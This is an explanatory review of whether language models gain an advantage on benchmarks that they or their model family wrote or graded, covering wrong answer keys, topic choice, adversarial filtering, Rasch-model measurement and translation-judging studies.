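# Does a language model gain an advantage on tests that it or its family wrote?

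## How language models write tests, and what it means to favour the author

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces text, such as answers, translations or computer code. Developers, buyers and regulators compare models by giving them the same test, usually called a benchmark. Each item in a test is a question or task together with the means of scoring it, such as a correct answer or a list of marking criteria. The model that takes the test is the answering model.

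Until recently people wrote nearly all of these tests, which is slow and expensive. *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, at more than $100,000. A language model wrote the paper's own English test for about $5. Fixed tests also become less useful over time, because leading models come to answer almost every item correctly and because published tests end up in the text that later models train on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave both of these reasons for generating its safety tests automatically.

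Language models now write many of the tests used to evaluate language models. The author model is the one that wrote the test items, and often it or a close relative from the same developer takes the test. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that people tend to do better on tests they wrote themselves. If the same holds for models, a company that uses its own model to write a test could unintentionally publish a ranking that places its own product too high.

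### The jobs in building a test

"Writing a test" covers writing the questions, setting the answer key (the answers that count as correct), removing faulty questions, and grading the responses. If a task has no single right answer, as with an essay or a translation, a rubric describing what earns marks replaces the key. A language model that grades other models' responses is called a judge.

One model can write the questions, write the answer key and grade the answers, or several models can share these jobs. The division matters because each job can give the model that does it a different advantage. A model that writes the questions may choose topics it handles well. One that writes the answer key may record its own mistakes as correct answers, then repeat them when it takes the test. One that grades the answers may give higher scores to prose that resembles its own.

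*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchMaker, a system in which one model does nearly all the work of producing a test. The user supplies only a description of what the test should assess. The model then writes a multiple-choice question, a worked rationale, the options and the correct label, checking each step and starting again if it finds an error. Next, it answers its own question several times. If its most frequent answer differs from the label, it compares the reasoning behind the two and chooses between them.

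The share of its answers that disagree with the key also serves as a difficulty rating. That rating correlated at 0.415 with the error rates of a panel of models, compared with 0.089 for the model's direct estimate of an item's difficulty. Each item costs half a cent. The scores of 12 models on these items correlated at 0.967 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a human-annotated test of knowledge and reasoning.

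The self-checks catch only errors that the model makes inconsistently. If it makes the same error every time, its repeated answers match the wrong key, so the item passes and even looks easy.

Zero-shot Benchmarking requires a person to write only two prompts. The first is for generating test items and has blanks for topic, difficulty, style, length and the supposed writer's background, which can be filled in about 9.8 million ways for the English chat test. The second contains instructions for a judge to grade an answer on a six-point scale. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote 500 items per task and also graded the answers of up to 22 systems. Different models can easily do the two jobs, though, and Pombal and colleagues tried 49 pairings of seven writers with seven judges.

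To validate their English test, they checked how often it ranked two models in the same order as Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. The two agreed on 86% of pairs. That is respectable, but it is very weak evidence about favouritism, because 22 models make 231 pairs and only 21 of them involve any given model. A test could rank its author wrongly against every rival and still agree with the Arena on 91% of pairs.

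Both systems date from early 2025 and ran on models that are now several generations old. Later research on bias has drawn on both. *Silencer* (Yuan and colleagues) used BenchMaker to generate its tests, and *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) took its item-writing prompt from Zero-shot Benchmarking.

Safety testing is where model-written tests have the firmest institutional footing in 2026. Here the author model invents situations instead of exam questions. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, an "auditor" model plays out a scenario with the model under test, and a judge scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Bloom, from Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, measures one chosen behaviour in depth and splits the work into four stages:

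- **Understanding.** A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and spells out what would count as an instance, which comes close to writing a rubric.
- **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour.
- **Rollout.** A model plays the user and any software tools while the tested model responds.
- **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

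A low score is usually the good result in such a test, so an author would favour itself by writing scenarios that fail to provoke its own bad habits. The choice of model does affect the results. Gupta and colleagues planted quirks in some models and swapped the model that ran the rollouts. For one quirk, the altered model and the normal one scored about one point apart when GPT-5 ran the rollouts, and about six points apart when the other models did. This doesn't show whether a model affects its own scores differently from other models' scores.

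Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. Version 3.0 followed in May, when an independent nonprofit took over development (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The new version includes Bloom and lets users adjust the auditor and the tested model separately. Anthropic, which has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, said the handover would help outsiders see the results as neutral. This changes who maintains the software, but a Claude model can still write the scenarios, since a nonprofit can run Petri with Claude as auditor just as Anthropic can.

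*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates writing, answering and grading more cleanly. Six to eight models each wrote tests to the same quotas for topic, format and difficulty, and a panel of ten to twelve models answered all of them. Filtering cut 16,669 items to 14,893. Software graded most answers by exact or numerical matching, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the remaining 22% or so. The separation is still incomplete, because smaller Gemini models were among both the writers and the answerers.

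### Author advantage as a counterfactual

Suppose model A writes a test to a given specification, say 200 multiple-choice questions on undergraduate chemistry. Now imagine that a different author, B, had written to the same specification, and that the same answering models, unchanged, had sat that version instead. Author advantage is the part of A's lead that would vanish in the switch. Papers often call it self-bias. As a formula:

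advantage of A = (A's score on A's test − A's score on B's test) − (other models' average on A's test − their average on B's test)

The second bracket removes the effect of one version being easier for every model. If A scores 84% on its own version and 76% on B's, while unrelated models average 70% and 67%, then A's advantage is 8 − 3 = 5 points. B has quirks too, so it is better to compare A's version with versions by several other authors. Any one test also involves some luck, so the definition uses the average over the many tests that each author might have written.

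If A scores highest on its own test, that doesn't prove it gained an advantage from writing the test, because A may simply be the best model. In that case, it also scores highest on B's version, and the formula gives roughly zero.

A common measure of a family's advantage on its own items does not account for how hard those items are for all models. Zheng and colleagues report each model family's accuracy on its own items minus its accuracy on items from other families, which is only the first bracket of the formula. On English computer science items, this gap was −9.1 points for Claude. But Claude's items were also about three points harder for the whole panel, judging by the items with exact scoring, so perhaps a third of the gap comes from the general difficulty of the items. Zheng and colleagues warn that a family may look biased only because it writes harder items.

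Contamination is also different from author advantage. A test is contaminated for a model if the model's training data contained the items or their answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on whether tests measure what they claim to, gives the example of a coding test assembled from a popular tutorial website. The top scorers are the models that trained on that site, and the test measures memory for particular solutions. Contamination can happen whoever wrote the items, and author advantage can exist on new items that no model has trained on.

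Self-bias and contamination can be hard to separate in practice. An author model may reproduce a published question from memory, which helps every model that trained on the same page. Contamination can also distort the measurement of self-bias. Yuan and colleagues measured self-bias by comparing a model's relative standing on its own test with its relative standing on a human-written one. Some models then seemed to be at a disadvantage on every model-written test, regardless of which model wrote it, because the human test had been in their training data and their standing on it was too high.

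Xu and colleagues compared the rank that a model receives on its own test with the average rank it receives on its peers' tests. This avoids using a contaminated human-written test as the baseline, but they acknowledge that the peers may have biases of their own.

An advantage might also extend to other models in the author's family. A model family is a group of models from one developer or lineage that share training data, training methods or weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Zheng and colleagues group models by developer, so GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini count as one family. This is convenient but a bit crude. Models from different developers can be related, because one company can build its model on weights that another has published. A developer can also change its data and methods so much between generations that its older and newer models share little.

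The definition must cover a model that writes mostly about subjects it is good at. Suppose the specification asks for undergraduate biology, and the author, a model strong in genetics, writes mostly genetics questions. The scores then mainly reflect knowledge of genetics, although the test is meant to measure biology. The model earns its marks by knowing the answers, but it still has an author advantage, because other authors would have spread the questions more widely and its lead would have been smaller.

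Yuan and colleagues call this question domain bias. Xu and colleagues found something close to it in translation, where a model that writes a passage together with its reference translation tends to avoid passages it cannot translate well. (Easy passages may be easy for every model, so this finding alone does not establish an advantage.)

The author knows the material, so it may deserve its score, depending on the test's specification. If the specification had called for genetics, the author's strength in genetics would be the ability being tested. If it had fixed the share of questions for each topic, as the quotas in BenchBench do, switching authors would not change the broad mix of topics. If the specification doesn't set the mix, there may be no correct mix to compare the author's with, only the mixes that the other available authors tend to produce. An advantage is therefore always relative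 to a specification and a set of alternative authors, and a figure reported without them is hard to interpret.

### The response matrix and a model of ability

In the opposite case, a model scores well on its own test because every model does. By the definition it has no advantage, but percentages can make it look as if it does. Explaining why takes a little measurement theory.

The raw data of any such study form a response matrix, a table with one row for each answering model and one column for each test item. Each cell records whether the model passed the item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* lists dozens of these tables, and the one for MMLU-Pro has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. A model's accuracy is the share of passes in its row, so it depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the items.

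Human testing has long had a way to pull them apart, and Truong and Koyejo, in *AI Measurement Science*, carry it over to language models. Ability is the underlying skill that the test is meant to measure, and each model gets one number for it. Each item gets one number for difficulty. The one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model, connects them:

logit P(pass) = ability − difficulty

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. A 50% chance of passing is 0 logits, 73% is 1, 88% is 2 and 95% is 3. Only differences on this scale are meaningful, and the zero point is a convention, as with degrees Celsius.

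Suppose an author model has ability 1.5 and a rival has ability 0.5. Every item on a test written by another author has difficulty 0. The author model's own test has difficulty −1.5 for every model, so it is easier but favours none of them.

| | Other author's test (difficulty 0) | Author model's own test (difficulty −1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Author model (ability 1.5) | 82% | 95% |
| Rival (ability 0.5) | 62% | 88% |

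The author model's test has easier items, which raise both models' scores by 1.5 logits and leave the gap between them at 1. Equivalently, the author model's odds of passing an item are 2.7 times the rival's on either test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* derives this constant gap as a general property of the Rasch model, in which difficulty drops out of the comparison between two models. Percentage scores can mislead in both directions. The author model's 95% on its own test looks suspicious next to its 82% on the other, while the rival's larger gain, 26 points against about 13, suggests that the author model has handicapped itself. Dividing the author model's score by the rival's, in the manner of the *Silencer* measure, also gives this second false impression, because the ratio falls from 1.31 to 1.08.

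A real author advantage is then an extra term that applies only when the author model answers its own items. An advantage of half a logit would raise the author model's score from 50% to 62% on items of difficulty 1.5, but only from 95% to 97% on the easy test in the table. The same advantage can therefore look large or negligible in percentage points, depending on how hard the author made the test.

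The Rasch model is a simplification that leaves out differences in how sharply the chance of passing each item rises with ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used a version that adds this as a discrimination value for each item. When this version was fitted to the results of 102 language models, its ability estimates predicted a model's rank on a different test of the same skill better than accuracy did. Many of the items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys, so low discrimination is a useful warning sign when a model wrote the key. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* reports that both versions fit AI test data well.

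The Rasch model can fit the table well overall and still fit particular cells badly. It requires test-takers to rank in the same order of ability on every item, and a language model that beats a rival at mathematics but loses to it at coding breaks that requirement. An author advantage breaks it too, because it makes certain items (columns) easier for only one model (row). In human testing, this kind of breach is called differential item functioning, which means that test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of passing an item. It can be detected only if the author model also takes items it didn't write. If it wrote every item, the extra half logit applies across its whole row, and the fitted Rasch model gives its ability as 2.0 instead of 1.5.

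## Tests with an answer key: how much the author gains and why

The most detailed evidence on tests with an answer key comes from *Silencer*. Yuan and colleagues had seven models each write a test of mathematical reasoning and a test of language understanding, and then had all seven take every test. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each used BenchMaker to write the questions, the options and the key, with 50 items per subtopic. The same seven also took MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, both of which have human-written questions and keys.

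On average, the models did better on their own tests than their scores on the human-written tests would predict. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, though these figures are not percentage points.

### How *Silencer* measures self-bias

Some authors write harder tests than others, which makes raw scores a poor guide. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a panel of reference models on the same test. They do this once for the model's own test and once for the human test, and subtract:

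self-bias = (model's score ÷ panel average, on its own test) − (model's score ÷ panel average, on the human test)

Suppose a model scores 80% on its own test, where the panel averages 64%, and 66% on the human test, where the panel averages 60%. It scores 25% above the panel average on its own test and 10% above it on the human test, so its self-bias is 0.80/0.64 − 0.66/0.60 = 1.25 − 1.10 = 0.15. Multiplying a self-bias by the panel average converts it to percentage points. At a panel average of 60%, the self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics is about 6 points, and the 0.058 in language is about 3.5.

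The size of the self-bias depends on the panel and on how the authors write. When Yuan and colleagues drew their panels at random from 16 models, self-bias on BenchMaker tests was 0.121 in mathematics, 0.080 in language and 0.110 in commonsense reasoning. They also tried AttrPrompt, an older method that gives the author random attributes, such as a topic, and asks for a matching item. It has none of BenchMaker's checks on the answer. With AttrPrompt, self-bias rose to 0.143 in mathematics and 0.115 in language, but barely changed in commonsense reasoning, at 0.109.

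### Wrong keys, choice of subject and wording

Yuan and colleagues traced the model's gain on its own test to mistakes it made in the answer key, the subjects it chose, and phrasing it may find easier to follow. They isolated each cause by letting the model control one part of the test and taking the other parts from elsewhere.

- **Wrong keys.** The questions are human and the model writes only the key.
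- **Choice of subject.** The model writes the questions. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then rewords them and supplies the key, standing in for human annotators who would have cost too much.
- **Wording.** The model paraphrases the human questions and the human key stays in place.

In each case they compared the model's relative score with its relative score on the untouched human test.

| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
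|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Choice of subject | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Wording | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Sum of the three | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Wrong answer keys are the largest source of the author's advantage on both tasks. They are also the least defensible of the three sources, because the model gets credit for wrong answers that match its own key, whereas an advantage from being strong in genetics at least reflects some knowledge of genetics.

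The small effect of subject choice may be partly due to BenchMaker, which requires the author to list attributes and spread its items across them. Without this requirement, an author could well write more items on the topics it tends to choose.

### How a wrong key pays its author

Suppose 12% of a test's answer keys are wrong. This rate is realistic, because in *Silencer* o3-mini judged 87.7% of the model-written keys to be correct, with a low of 82% for Qwen-Plus and a high of 93% for QwQ-32B. The model that wrote the test then takes it in a fresh session, with no memory of writing it. Because it reasons much as it did before, it repeats its mistake on 70% of the wrongly keyed items. A rival model happens to make the same mistake on 20% of them.

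The author collects 0.12 × 70 = 8.4 points from the bad items and the rival 0.12 × 20 = 2.4, so the gap is 6 points. (The 70% and 20% are invented for the example, but at a panel average of 60% the result is 0.10 on the *Silencer* scale, which is close to the measured effect of wrong keys in mathematics.)

The author's 6-point lead on the items with a faulty key understates how much the key distorts the comparison. With a correct key, the author could have passed at most the 30% of those items on which it doesn't repeat its error, worth 3.6 points. A rival that knows the right answer to 60% of them would have earned 7.2. The faulty key therefore turns a rival's lead of at least 3.6 points into a 6-point lead for the author, a shift of at least 9.6 points.

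Yuan and colleagues also prove that, averaged over any group of models, a model is at least as likely to match its own answer key as a key from the group. If model A gives answer y to a question with probability p_A(y), its fresh answer matches a key it wrote earlier with probability Σ p_A(y)², summed over the possible answers. It matches a key written by model B with probability Σ p_A(y) p_B(y). Averaged over the group, the first probability minus the second is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative.

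With just two models, putting these probabilities into the formula for author advantage from the previous section gives something very simple:

advantage = Σ [p_A(y) − p_B(y)]²

It is zero only if the two models give every answer equally often. (With no third model in the comparison, it counts what B gains from its own key as well as what A gains from A's.)

A can have an advantage on its own key even if it scores lower there than on B's. Suppose A gives answer X 60% of the time and Y 40%, while B always gives X. On A's key, A scores 52% and B scores 60%. On B's key, A scores 60% and B scores 100%. A trails by 8 points on its own key and by 40 on B's, so its advantage is 32 points.

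The proof treats writing a key and answering a question as two draws from the same distribution. This fits a model that simply answers its own question reasonably well, but it fits BenchMaker less well, because there the author revises its label before any model takes the test. The proof also covers only agreement between answers and the key, not whether either is correct. If A is always right and B is often wrong, A still has an "advantage" in this sense when it writes the key, even though its key is the better one. Only the part of the advantage that comes from wrong answers in the key is a fault in the test.

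The author's advantage from a wrong key then depends on how often its rivals make the same mistakes. If they always do, every model gets credit for the wrong answer and none gains an advantage. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to choose the same wrong answers, and more so when they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), models that failed an item picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options.

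In the example, a rival that misses 40% of the wrongly keyed items, and gives the author's wrong answer in 87% of those cases, matches the key on 35% of them instead of 20%. The gap shrinks from 6 points to about 4. If models keep converging on the same errors as they improve, the author's advantage over rivals from a bad key should shrink, though its close relatives may still share that advantage.

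Errors that models share are hard to find. On the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though on 98.4% of the items at least one model was right. So other models' agreement with an answer key is weak evidence that the key is right.

The same gap exists in *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, April 2026), a well-designed system in which 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and solved one another's. If at least one solver disagrees with the key, a verifier, GPT-5.4, rechecks it and either replaces the answer or discards the problem. It discarded 11 of the 570 problems. But the verifier does not recheck a problem when every solver agrees with the key, and about 39% of the valid problems were passed by every solver.

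GPT-5.4, the verifier, also competes in MathDuels and has the top solving score, so its own mistakes might end up in the corrected keys. Xu, Jin and colleagues reran the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier. Among the problems both models kept, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time. They differed on two problems, and each was wrong on one. A verifier can therefore gain very little advantage, at least on mathematics with a single checkable answer.

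### How far to trust the *Silencer* numbers

The percentages for the three causes are less exact than they look, because the parts add up to more than the self-bias they are meant to explain. In mathematics they sum to 0.137, a third more than the 0.103 measured directly, and in language the sum is about a fifth too high. The "67%" given for wrong keys in mathematics is a share of that larger sum. As a share of the self-bias measured directly, wrong keys alone would account for 89% in mathematics and 95% in language, leaving little for the other two causes.

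The separate effects need not add up to the author's total advantage, because their causes probably overlap. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of wrong keys on human-written questions, but a model that writes about what it knows probably makes fewer errors in the keys to its own questions. Adding the separate measurements would then count the overlap twice. The ranking of the causes is more certain, since wrong keys have nearly four times the effect of the next cause in mathematics and seven times in language.

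Attempts to remove each cause only partly support even the order of the causes. In mathematics, self-bias fell slightly more when other models reworded the questions (from 0.121 to 0.107) than when the author reconsidered its keys in light of other models' answers (from 0.121 to 0.111). But the second treatment was weak, raising the share of correct keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Yuan and colleagues used o3-mini in place of people, which adds a further doubt. To measure the effect of subject choice, they had o3-mini supply both the wording of the questions and the key. They also had it judge which of the test-writing models' keys were correct. OpenAI made o3-mini and two of the seven test-writing models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If the three share mistakes, o3-mini will have accepted some wrong GPT keys as correct, and the GPT models will have received credit under its "human" key for errors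 that the experiment was supposed to exclude.

#### Contaminated baselines

Contamination of the human tests makes some models' self-bias look too small. Yuan and colleagues checked for it with a statistical method called ConStat and found significant contamination for two models in mathematics (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B) and four in language.

ConStat predicts a model's score on the human-written test from its scores on model-written ones, and flags the model if it beats the prediction. This is not a fully independent check for contamination, because it measures nearly the same discrepancy that contamination was meant to explain. It would also flag an uncontaminated model that is better at competition problems than at the kind of problems models write.

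Contamination distorts the self-bias figure for each model but does not affect the average. In this first experiment, the seven models that wrote the tests were also the reference panel. Each model's score on a test is divided by the average of the seven, so the results must average exactly 1 on any test, however many models have memorised it. The human tests therefore contribute exactly 1 to the average self-bias and cannot distort it. The 0.103 means that the models scored, on average, 10.3% above the panel average on tests they had written.

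#### Ratios and difficulty

Difficulty is the more serious problem. Dividing by the panel average is meant to correct for it but does so only partly, because the ratio between two models' scores shrinks on an easier test even if neither has an advantage, as in the previous section's table. Models with abilities of 1 and 0 logits score 73% and 50% on a test of difficulty 0, a ratio of 1.46. On a test 2 logits easier, they score 95% and 88%, a ratio of 1.08.

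By the same arithmetic, a weak model that writes an easy test will seem to have an advantage on it. *SHELF* (2026) describes work by Gill and colleagues, who had models write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The new items met the annotation guidelines but were easier for models than the human-written originals.

If all seven authors had written equally easy tests, the errors would cancel in the average, for the same reason that contamination does. They don't cancel if stronger models write harder tests. For example, the model of ability 1 might write the test of difficulty 0, and the model of ability 0 the easier one. Relative to the pair's average, the first model then scores 1.19 on its own test and the second scores 0.96 on its own. The mean is 1.07, an apparent self-bias of 0.07 without any favouritism. If the stronger model writes the easier test instead, the apparent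 self-bias is −0.07.

An artefact of that size could account for the entire result in language and most of the result in mathematics. In MathDuels, stronger models tend to write harder problems. Across the 19 models, the published ratings for solving problems and for the difficulty of the problems they wrote correlate at about 0.6. Those models were told to make their problems as hard as they could, so the correlation may not be the same in BenchMaker, but a correlation in this direction would inflate the *Silencer* averages.

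This objection applies less to the wrong-key result, because every author labelled the same human questions and only the keys differed. It seems reasonable to believe that authors gain from their own wrong keys, but to remain unsure whether the full effect in 2025 was nearer 0.10 or 0.05. Fitting abilities and difficulties to the same response matrix on the logit scale would narrow this down and take very little work.

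### An earlier measurement, from 2024

*Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024), which came before *Silencer*, compared six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of the GPT, Llama and Mixtral families. The models wrote labelled examples for three routine language tasks, with two datasets per task: sorting user requests by intent, finding names in text, and rating how similar two sentences are. Each model then did the tasks on its own data and on the other models' data.

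Their measure, the bias factor, uses subtraction where *Silencer* uses division:

bias factor = (model's score − panel average, on its own data) − (the same difference, averaged over the other authors' data)

This measure needs no human-written test, so contamination of one can't affect it. It is nearly the same as the author advantage defined in the previous section, but the panel average includes the model itself, which with six models shrinks the result to five sixths of that advantage. Like any measure in percentage points, it is still sensitive to difficulty.

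According to the abstract, smaller models favour their own data and larger ones do not, but the results support this only weakly. The small Mixtral model had a higher average bias factor than the large one (+0.061 against +0.016), as the claim predicts, but GPT-4o had a higher one than the smaller GPT-4o mini (+0.033 against +0.019).

The results table mistakenly gives the large Llama model's sum over the six datasets, −0.095, instead of its mean, −0.016. The small model's figure is −0.038, so the error makes Llama appear to fit the claim. With the correct mean, Llama also goes the opposite way, and only one of the three families supports the claim.

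Even Mixtral's results give only weak support. More than half of its total comes from one result, +0.223 for rating the similarity of tweets, and without it the average drops to +0.030. Each dataset had only 200 test examples, so chance alone could move an ordinary accuracy score by about three percentage points. The mean across all six models is around 0.01. The remaining evidence supports only a small, uneven effect on easy tasks, and there is no sound evidence that model size matters.

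### Results with newer models

Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on whether the effect persists. Most examined it only to check their own test for bias.

*Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a test built from synthetic medical records, seems at first to show an author at a disadvantage. Kimi 2.5 Thinking wrote the patient charts. To see whether this favoured Kimi models, the researchers had GPT-5.3 write new charts for 100 of the patients. They report that GPT did worse on its own version, "the opposite of a home-field advantage".

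A fall in GPT's own score on the GPT version doesn't show whether GPT had an advantage. Every model's score for finding information in the charts fell on that version, by between 0.058 and 0.144, so it was harder for all of them. GPT had an advantage if its score fell by less than the others'. The summarising task gives better evidence. No model's score there moved by more than 0.027, and no change was statistically significant. This fits with the small effect of wording in *Silencer*, since the second author changed only how the charts were written.

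In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), four models wrote tests of spotting anomalies in text, and 12 models answered them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the test that GPT-4o wrote, and the paper concludes that an author doesn't systematically favour its own family. But Claude may have been better at the task, so GPT-4o could have gained five points from writing the test and still scored below it. The four models that wrote the tests are also old, all dating from 2024.

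In BenchBench, Zheng and colleagues describe the effects within a developer's family as "typically modest". Their figures don't adjust for difficulty, as the previous section explained, but they did remove items that looked ambiguous or wrongly keyed before scoring. The share removed ranged from 3.5% of GPT-5 mini's items to 14.1% of Qwen3-Next's. If wrong keys are the main cause of author advantage, we would expect modest effects once these items were removed.

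Builders can also design a test so that its author never has to work out the answers. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a test of how well models judge conversations. The author model writes two conversations about the same document and plants one flaw, following an instruction that sets the type of flaw and which conversation gets it. That instruction serves as the answer key, and a separate verifier model confirms that the flaw is in the right turn and nowhere else. A human audit still found faulty items among the hardest ones, which are dropped from the final test. The author could also still gain an advantage, because the answering model has to name which of seven types of flaw was planted. Two of the types are "evasion" and "disorganized", and an answer that wanders around the point could pass for either. A model that plants what it regards as evasion may be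 more likely than a rival to call it evasion later.

None of these studies separates the causes again on current models. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions of a given difficulty, which should mean fewer wrong keys. But test writers now ask for harder questions, because the old ones no longer distinguish between models, and harder questions are closer to the limit of what the model writing them can answer reliably. The rate of wrong keys could therefore rise or fall, and that rate is worth asking for when a developer presents results on a test that its own model wrote.

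### When a model's failures decide which items stay

A model's mistakes can also determine which items a test includes. In adversarial filtering, the test's builders give one model a large pool of items and keep the ones it gets wrong. This is meant to make the test harder, but it makes the test hardest for the model used for filtering.

Suppose models A and B are equally able and each passes 800 of 1,000 items. The test's builders keep only the 200 items that A failed. When A retakes them, it fails 180 again and scores 10%. B had failed only half of those 200, so it scores 50%, 40 points above A. In the Rasch model, the extra term for A on these items is negative.

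Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) documented this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models, none larger than 1.5 billion parameters. They filtered four existing tests with a method called AFLite. It takes a model's internal representation of each item, trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the training data, discards the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest. They used each of the 18 models in turn as the filter and had all 18 take every filtered version.

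The filtered tests were harder. In MNLI, one of the four, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and guessing gives about 33%. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it.

Nearly every model also fell several places in the ranking when the test had gone through a filter built on the same model, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which already ranked too low to fall. The tested copy and the filtering copy had separate final training and shared only their starting weights, so the handicap carries over from one version of a model to another.

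People can also do the filtering. For ANLI, a similar test, human writers composed items until a particular model answered wrongly, and in the second and third rounds that model was RoBERTa-large. Most of the models that Phang and colleagues tried on those rounds scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-large scored markedly worse. A model can do worse than guessing only by being consistently wrong, and the same tendency to repeat errors raises a model's score on a test it wrote when its errors are in the answer key.

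Wrong keys make this worse. If an item's key is wrong and the filtering model answers correctly, the filter records a failure and keeps the item. Errors that were rare in the full pool become more common in the filtered test, and each one lowers the model's score for a correct answer. Phang and colleagues found that the items surviving a strong filter were the ones on which human annotators had agreed least. They couldn't tell how many were mislabelled and how many were just hard or ambiguous.

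Filtering can also change what a test covers. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, pointed out that it can remove all the questions that test a skill the task requires, if the filtering model already answers them correctly. The test then no longer penalizes a rival model that lacks that skill.

Whether a model gains or loses from filtering a test depends on the rule used. Keeping the items it fails lowers its score, and keeping the items it answers in line with the key, as BenchMaker's self-checks tend to do, should raise it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, raises the concern that filtering could help the models that did it, because models from five families filtered its items. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only exact version that both filtered items and took the test, and the paper reasons that a bias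 would lift it above other Claude models. But Claude Sonnet 4 may be safer or less safe than its relatives for reasons unrelated to the filter, and that comparison can't separate such a difference from a filter effect. Giving the same models a version of the test that Claude had not filtered would separate the two.

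## Tests with open-ended answers: separating the writing from the grading

Translations and essays have no answer key, so a model that writes a test of this kind can't benefit from its own mistakes in the key. But if the model also grades the answers, a high score on its own test doesn't show whether the material suited it or the grading was generous.

In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024), the same model asks follow-up questions and grades the replies, which makes the effects of writing and grading hard to separate. Llama-3.1-70B gave itself higher scores than other interviewers gave it, but it also gave other models high scores, and it may have asked easier questions.

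Xu and colleagues tried to separate writing a test from grading it, mainly with translation tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, all from the first half of 2025, each wrote tests and graded translations, and all three translated every text. Most of the results concern translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. Models still make mistakes in these languages because they have relatively little written material to learn from. But all three models translated Chinese into English so well that their scores on any one model's test differed by less than 0.1 on a six-point scale.

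The study has three conditions:

- **Writing only.** One model writes 200 texts in the source language. MetricX-QE, a program that estimates the quality of a translation without a reference translation, scores the results.
- **Grading only.** The 200 texts come from FLORES-200, a human-written collection, and one model grades the translations from 1 to 6.
- **Both.** One model writes the 200 texts and grades the translations.

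For each text, the scores put the three translations in order, with 1 as the best rank. Self-bias is then a difference between average ranks:

self-bias = (model's rank on its own test) − (average of its ranks on its peers' tests)

A negative figure means that the model does better on its own test. Ranks avoid one weakness of the *Silencer* ratios, because a text that is easier for every model can leave their order unchanged. The averages over the four languages were:

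| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grading only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All nine figures are negative. When a model did both jobs, it also came first on its own test:

| Average rank of | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
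| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Someone choosing a translation model would therefore pick a different one depending on the test. Claude comes last on the tests the other two models wrote, but first on its own test, by the widest margin in the table.

### Whether the two biases add up

Xu and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusions that the biases from writing and grading are additive and that doing both jobs always produces more bias than doing either one. For Gemini and GPT, grading alone produced a larger bias than doing both. The two separate biases sum to −0.43 for Gemini and −0.68 for GPT, but the biases from doing both were much smaller, at −0.26 and −0.29. For Claude, the separate biases sum to −0.40, and the bias from doing both was larger, at −0.55.

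Part of the mismatch may come from the design, since each condition changes more than which job the model does. The grading-only condition uses human texts instead of model-written ones, and the writing-only condition replaces the judge with MetricX. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the grading-only results aren't directly comparable with the others.

A cleaner experiment would keep the texts fixed and change the judge. For example, Gemini, GPT and Claude would each grade the translations of Claude's Bemba texts, then those of the other two models' texts. Claude's rank on its own texts under the other two judges would show its gain from writing, and its rank on the other models' texts when it is the judge would show its gain from grading. Any further gain when Claude both writes and grades would be a combined effect.

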